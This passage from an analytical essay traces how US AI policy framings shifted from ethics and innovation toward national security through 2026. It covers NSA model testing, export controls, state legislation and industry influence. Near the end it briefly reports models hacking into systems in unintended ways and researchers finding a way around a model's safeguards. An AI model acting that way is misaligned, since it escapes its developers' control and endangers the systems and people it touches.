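| Public posts | 4,895,518 | 242,804 (5%) | 925,642 (19%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Posts by members of Congress | 1,477 | 413 (28%) | 417 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 3,921 (68%) | 5,170 (90%) | 3,957 (69%) |

The totals for Congress don't show how much the framing changed over the three years. Ethics rose from almost none of the posts about AI to about half, overtaking innovation, and competition rose steadily from almost none to about a quarter. Innovation still appeared in between 20 and 50 per cent of posts in any week, so the new framings did not push it out, even when measured by share of posts. This was possible partly because many posts had no framing. The three totals add up to 1,017, so at least 460 of the 1,477 posts contained none of the keywords. Most posts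 that did have a framing had only one, and Schiff found little growth in mixtures such as ethics with competition. By 2019 the framings coexisted but had not merged into a single policy image.

The congressional figures are reasonably reliable. Schiff read 1,000 of the posts and found that the keywords had classified them well. But members posted about AI fewer than ten times a week on average, so an early share of "almost none" is based on a handful of posts. The newspaper figures are much less reliable. A long article is likely to contain a word like "growth" or "change" whatever its subject, which helps explain why nine in ten count as innovation. Schiff also reports that ethics rose from about 70 per cent of the articles to more than 90, which is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 68 per cent.

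Schiff then asked whether the public had led Congress. In weeks when public posting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about AI roughly 22 per cent more than their weekly average. The increase was 20 per cent for posts about innovation. The estimates for ethics (13 per cent) and competition (4 per cent) were not statistically significant. Congressional posting had almost no effect on public posting, at 1 to 3 per cent. A second model, which included the newspaper and estimated influence over the following two weeks, gave similar results.

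These are correlations, and Schiff warns that an outside event could have moved both series. They still suggest that Congress's growing attention to AI ethics was not a response to the people who posted about AI. Even at the end of the period, only 8 per cent of their posts concerned ethics. Members of Congress probably took the subject from academics, campaigners or each other. In the 1960s crime case, by contrast, public concern and congressional attention rose together.

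The keyword lists limit what we can learn from the study about the later change. Schiff counted "safe", "threat" and "humanity" as ethics words, so a post warning that AI threatened humanity would have counted as ethics. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" framing has since emerged that combines parts of ethics with existential risk. Extending the series to 2023 with the same lists would not show whether existential safety had pushed out ethics, because both would be counted as ethics.

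The competition framing does not fit the two-step account well. The account places national security last, but the competition framing was growing in Congress alongside ethics more than three years before the extinction statement. It was also present in the years between. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, which began with the session at which Sam Altman asked for regulation. Company representatives often invoked rivalry between countries at these hearings, and speakers cautioned the senators against adopting China's model of regulation. Schiff's category is not identical to the national-security framing, since it includes words such as "competitive" and "advantage" that could describe ordinary business. Even so, the change in 2025 looks more like the promotion of an existing framing than the arrival of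 a new one. This is consistent with the theory, since a rival image may circulate for years before an institution adopts it, but not with a neat sequence of three periods.

Official documents show a similar mixture. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They distinguished threat language, which names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional measures, from risk language, which describes diffuse future harms and calls for prevention through ordinary regulation. They also labelled passages by theme. In Biden's 2023 order, regulation accounted for 20 per cent of the labels and militarisation for under 2 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, regulation accounted for 3 per cent and militarisation for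 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to institutions. Defence bodies write about adversaries and executive departments write about managing risk because those are their jobs. They also noticed that most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's presidency, but they had too few documents to decide between the two explanations. They chose the 25 texts for relevance rather than sampling them by year, so the study cannot show a trend. It does show how a change of venue can look like a change in policymakers' views. If the White House publishes the most discussed document one year and a security body does so the next, the language of American AI policy will change even though neither institution has changed how it writes.

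Guo and Zhang provide some evidence that the vocabulary of ethics outlasted 2023. In their American texts from 2023 to 2025, the terms with the most links to others were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system", much the vocabulary one would expect from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. But they pooled the three years, and their texts include Biden's order, so their results cannot show whether the use of these terms fell in 2025.

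### Research, funding and company language

If fear of extinction were crowding out work on present harms, researchers and money should have moved away from that work. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as mixed. These nearly equal counts are hard to reconcile with crowding out, but totals for the whole period could hide a shift within it, and specialised conferences guarantee each field some space.

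Researchers in the two fields rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that the top 1 per cent of authors by number of connections lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. This separation lets one field grow without weakening the other. It also means that a government that takes its advisers from only one field may hear little about the other's concerns.

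Grants made in 2023 show no sign that the new framings reduced funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on work focused on present harms. However, foundations take months to arrange a grant, so a change in priorities in spring 2023 might not have shown up until later.

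Company language is the most likely place to find new framings displacing old ones, and Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo argue in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) that this happened at OpenAI. They collected 424 articles from the company's website, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used these words most announced a new compliance officer, and they appeared only in the officer's previous job title at Uber. "Safe" and its variants appeared 13 times in 2016, 121 times in 2019 and 687 times in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety. In its web articles, governance, security, reliability and transparency cluster around the word "safety".

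The counts do not show a fall in OpenAI's use of "ethics", which appeared twice in 2019, once in 2023 and seven times in 2024, its highest total. OpenAI never used the word much, so "safety" had little to displace. The figures are totals, not shares, so some of the growth in "safe" may only mean that OpenAI was publishing more. Word counts can also combine different meanings of a word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward.

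A new framing can also absorb an old one, rather than replace it or sit alongside it. A company can keep working on bias but describe it as a safety problem for engineers to measure and reduce. Wilfley and colleagues object that this favours technical staff and leaves out affected communities and social scientists, who might have asked whether the company should build the system at all. On their view, the company still works on the topic, but different people have a say over it. This is close to what Baumgartner and Jones mean by a change of image. However, Wilfley and colleagues infer the change in who has a say from OpenAI's language and did not observe decisions inside the company.

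Their yearly figures cover nine terms, none of which concerns China or national security. The figures therefore cannot show whether the language of rivalry that Abiri found in OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government replaced the language of safety or appeared alongside it.

### Institutional authority

At the end of 2023, official decisions in the United States gave the distraction argument little support. Biden's order gave considerable space to present harms, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. The Bletchley summit fits the argument better, since three of its four risk roundtables concerned catastrophe and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national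 governments were better placed to handle present harms, which was a reasonable position provided that someone did handle them.

The American evidence is now much weaker. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended both its sections on discrimination and its reporting duties. Whittaker and Buolamwini had expected the existential-safety framing to displace the ethics framing, but both lost authority in the executive branch on the same day. The national-security framing might be better at displacing others because, as Abiri suggests, it turns a choice among several legitimate policies into a question of national survival. Fear of extinction could have had the same effect in 2023, but Biden's officials treated extinction as one risk among many.

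Britain comes closer to what the critics feared, because its renamed institute dropped bias from its remit but kept its tests for catastrophic risks. The change came so soon after Vance's speech that American pressure is a likelier immediate cause than talk of extinction. A critic could still answer that the earlier framing made the change easier. Sunak set up the institute to examine the most advanced models, so societal harms were a secondary part of its remit and easy to cut. The studies of attention and language can't settle this, because they did not track the institute's staff, budget or remit.

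## Whether anyone has held a monopoly over AI policy

One commission and one congressional committee ran the nuclear power programme, so its opponents had a clear target. The advocates of each new framing of AI may have had nobody to dislodge, if officials had never settled who was responsible for AI. But large AI companies may have come close to controlling the issue, and in 2026 American security agencies acquired a role like that of the early nuclear institutions.

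### An issue without a subsystem

The best evidence that AI had no settled subsystem comes from American state legislatures. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied them between 2019 and 2022, when AI had no stable coalitions and no obvious institutional home. In December 2021 they emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. About two thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose between stressing AI's benefits for innovation and its social and ethical risks, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans chose the risks.

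The parties differed more over what to do. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. They also differed where AI touched an old dispute, such as policing. The risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits according to 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators answered, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI, so the survey may overstate the agreement between the parties.

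Jacobson and colleagues then followed four sets of laws through hearings, debates and votes. Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, helped draft the bill, which originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some opponents denied that the software was racially biased, and a defence lawyer argued that the existing bail system was the greater injustice. The sponsor, a Republican, dropped this requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect the tools, and the bill passed unanimously.

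In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil-rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for the pause, although it was a stricter measure.

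To explain such differences, Jacobson and colleagues introduce the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching an issue to whichever existing policy area gives it the best chance. Unlike seeking a friendlier venue, this doesn't require moving the issue to another institution. Colorado's legislature handled both bills, but the facial-recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so it didn't look like another fight over criminal justice. In Idaho, a civil-liberties witness described a lawsuit over algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested, because it was now about the state's use of AI in general.

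The two strategies overlap, since a new image can also bring in new committees. The difference matters most for a new issue. Campaigners against pesticides had to move the issue out of the agriculture committees, whereas campaigners on AI could choose where to take their issue first.

The early agreement weakened as these choices became settled. Legislators of both parties disliked secret algorithms, but they divided when a bill went beyond notice and consent or concerned racial discrimination, on which the parties already had fixed positions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was never real. Republicans may have accepted mild rules because these implicitly endorsed the use of AI, while Democrats may have seen the same rules as a first step towards stricter ones. AI developers, whose lobbying had been haphazard, also became better organised. The four cases directly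 show the division over race, but they end in 2022 and provide little evidence about the later lobbying.

If nobody controlled AI policy before 2023, the closer parallel in nuclear policy is the 1950s, when politicians built institutions for a new technology, rather than the 1970s, when they dismantled them. This is an inference from a study of the states, but federal policy is consistent with it, since no federal agency had recognised responsibility for AI either.

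### The influence of AI companies

A critic of the industry could reply that the largest AI companies soon filled the gap. These companies train the models and are the first to learn what they can do, and officials who want to test an unreleased model usually need the developer's cooperation. The nuclear specialists' expertise gave them a similar advantage.

Some legislators are also more willing than others to listen to companies. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did among seven groups worth consulting on AI. This difference does not show that companies got what they asked for.

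Two episodes in 2026 are more direct evidence. In May the White House prepared an executive order that would have asked developers for access to advanced models 90 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the draft collapsed after the industry complained of overregulation. The order that Trump signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

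On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, a separate team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, which comes close to recognising them as responsible for the issue.

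The draft order is weaker evidence than it first appears. The consultancy EY reports that White House officials, as well as companies, had objected to it. Trump explained, in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The companies were therefore pressing a president who already agreed with them, and we can't tell how much difference they made. They also got a shorter review rather than none.

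Developers have also lost outright. In the hearings on Colorado's facial-recognition bill, the only two opposing witnesses came from Clearview AI, which sells the technology, and a security-industry association. All six academics who gave evidence supported the bill, and it passed. Developers had not yet organised their lobbying then, but even in June 2026 Anthropic, by then one of the world's most important AI companies, could not stop the government from restricting its two newest models. The companies have more influence than any other outside group, but they lack the recognised responsibility for policy that a monopoly needs.

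### Security agencies in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software. This ability can help defenders repair computer systems and attackers break into them. The administration's main response was the June order, Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

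The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

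Trump followed the order with a national-security memorandum, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to 5 June. It directs officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff and to help companies protect their models and data centres. It also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy.

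A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

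On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it broadly after officials agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The order calls the review voluntary, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its product for 18 days may not feel free to refuse.

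Judged by the three tests for a monopoly, the NSA has a definite institutional responsibility, because it decides which models the process covers, but it shares that responsibility. The order also names the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Commerce Department imposed the controls in June. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had signed separate agreements with developers on 5 May for access to unreleased models. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that an NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but it has no recognised right to that access.

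The agencies have a weaker legal position than the nuclear institutions, which Congress created. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that a compulsory licensing system would need statutory authority, and the order cites none. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export-control rules fit the June action poorly. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list.

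The arrangement also lacks a widely accepted image to support it. Almost everyone favours national security, but people disagree about whether it justifies government approval of models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June controls arbitrary because officials acted after the models' release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold of danger. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model but wants Congress and the courts to supervise the decision.

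The security agencies most resemble a policy monopoly in their ability to dampen pressure for change, because people can't easily object to rules they haven't read. The test is classified, and officials did not publish the framework for reviewing models that they completed in August. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covered. The nuclear institutions kept control for about twenty years, but the secrecy of 2026 led to a letter from several senators and demands for hearings within weeks.

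The agencies have therefore claimed authority over one part of AI policy, the testing of advanced models for cyber capabilities. They have not yet defeated a serious challenge to that claim, and most of AI policy falls outside it.

### Challenges to a monopoly

Two public letters in July show how little agreement there was even within the industry. On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not. Two days later 1,324 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that AI development could outrun human control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes both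 letters.

The open-weights letter challenges the security agencies more directly, because a government cannot easily restrict a model after people have downloaded it. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks officials to build on their existing monitoring of new models, so its signatories could accept the NSA's role and still want officials to do more. Both letters are evidence of rival policy images, but a monopoly can survive rival images if its critics have no other institution to appeal to.

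Critics of AI companies have other venues. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The commission and the states are using existing powers and do not need the NSA's permission.

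These cases count heavily against a monopoly over AI policy as a whole, whether by companies or by security agencies. They count less against a narrow monopoly over testing, because a court could order OpenAI to protect children without affecting the NSA's classified process. Lawsuits mattered so much in nuclear policy because judges reviewed the reactor licences directly. No court has yet made a comparable ruling on the review of AI models.

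Congress may provide the hardest test. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs can then hold hearings on the secret framework, as earlier chairs did to claim new issues, without first writing a bill. Before the election, members had introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, and the Congressional Research Service had raised the possibility of compulsory testing before release. But a new law would normally need Trump's signature, and Democratic chairs could also decide to write the security agencies' role into law, which would strengthen it.

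### What caused the turn in 2026

Baumgartner and Jones would expect a contest over the image of AI to come before a large change in policy, but in 2026 a new capability came first. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the Commerce Department signed its testing agreements in early May, and Trump signed the order in June. The order closely fits the explanation that this capability prompted the change, since the NSA judges models by their cyber capabilities and most of the other provisions concern defending computer systems. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also treats Mythos as one of the developments that made the administration reconsider its hands-off approach.

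The official language had hardly changed by then. The order opens by attributing American leadership in AI to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, much as the administration had argued in 2025. If a new image had caused the turn, we would expect to find it in the order. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, but this came months after the decisions it might have explained.

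Officials could, however, have responded to Mythos by asking Congress for a licensing law or putting a civilian regulator in charge. They chose the NSA and a classified test, and they had already been describing advanced models as a security matter for more than a year. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security. Most likely, Mythos determined when policy changed and the existing national-security framing helped determine who took charge. The framing's influence is uncertain, though, because the NSA knows a great deal about software flaws and officials might have chosen it under any framing.

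Klare also points to rogue behaviour by models and to a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Rogue behaviour poorly explains the June order, whose provisions deal with people who misuse AI, not with models that act against their developers' wishes. It better explains the September accord, which says companies should make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord followed disclosures of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

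The dispute with the Defense Department began in February, when Anthropic insisted that the department not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Klare connects this dispute with the memorandum's provision on ending contracts. Officials acted on export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Transformer notes that the government's hostility to Anthropic makes its motive hard to establish.

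### Two narratives at once

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, offers a different reading of these events in an essay for the Internet Governance Project. He argues that AI policy has followed two incompatible narratives for the past four years. In one, AI could escape human control, so governments should slow its development and cooperate across borders. In the other, the United States is in a race with China, so it should speed up development and reject safety rules that apply before release. Mueller complains that the leading companies and the Trump administration now try to believe both.

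Mueller's main example is the June order, because it begins by praising freedom from regulation and then sets up a government review of new models. The export controls followed ten days later. Mueller also criticises Anthropic for supporting "Pacing the Frontier", which would need China's cooperation, while wanting to deny China advanced chips. This criticism is weaker, because employees of many companies signed the statement and did not necessarily speak for their employers.

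The two narratives conflict for anyone who wants a general slowdown, because no country can both slow down and race at full speed. They conflict less over the kind of review in the June order, since the national-security framing can also justify testing models, and a 30-day check causes little delay. Mueller concedes part of this, observing that the race narrative itself encourages officials to exclude foreigners and even to license American models. The administration may therefore have reached its controls mostly through the race narrative, without accepting the other.

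Mueller prefers a third narrative, in which AI is one part of a global digital economy and markets limit it as they limit other industries. On this view there is no national race, because American and Chinese companies depend on each other's technology and customers choose between them. This narrative has few advocates in government, but the companies that signed the open-weights letter have commercial reasons to favor some of its conclusions.
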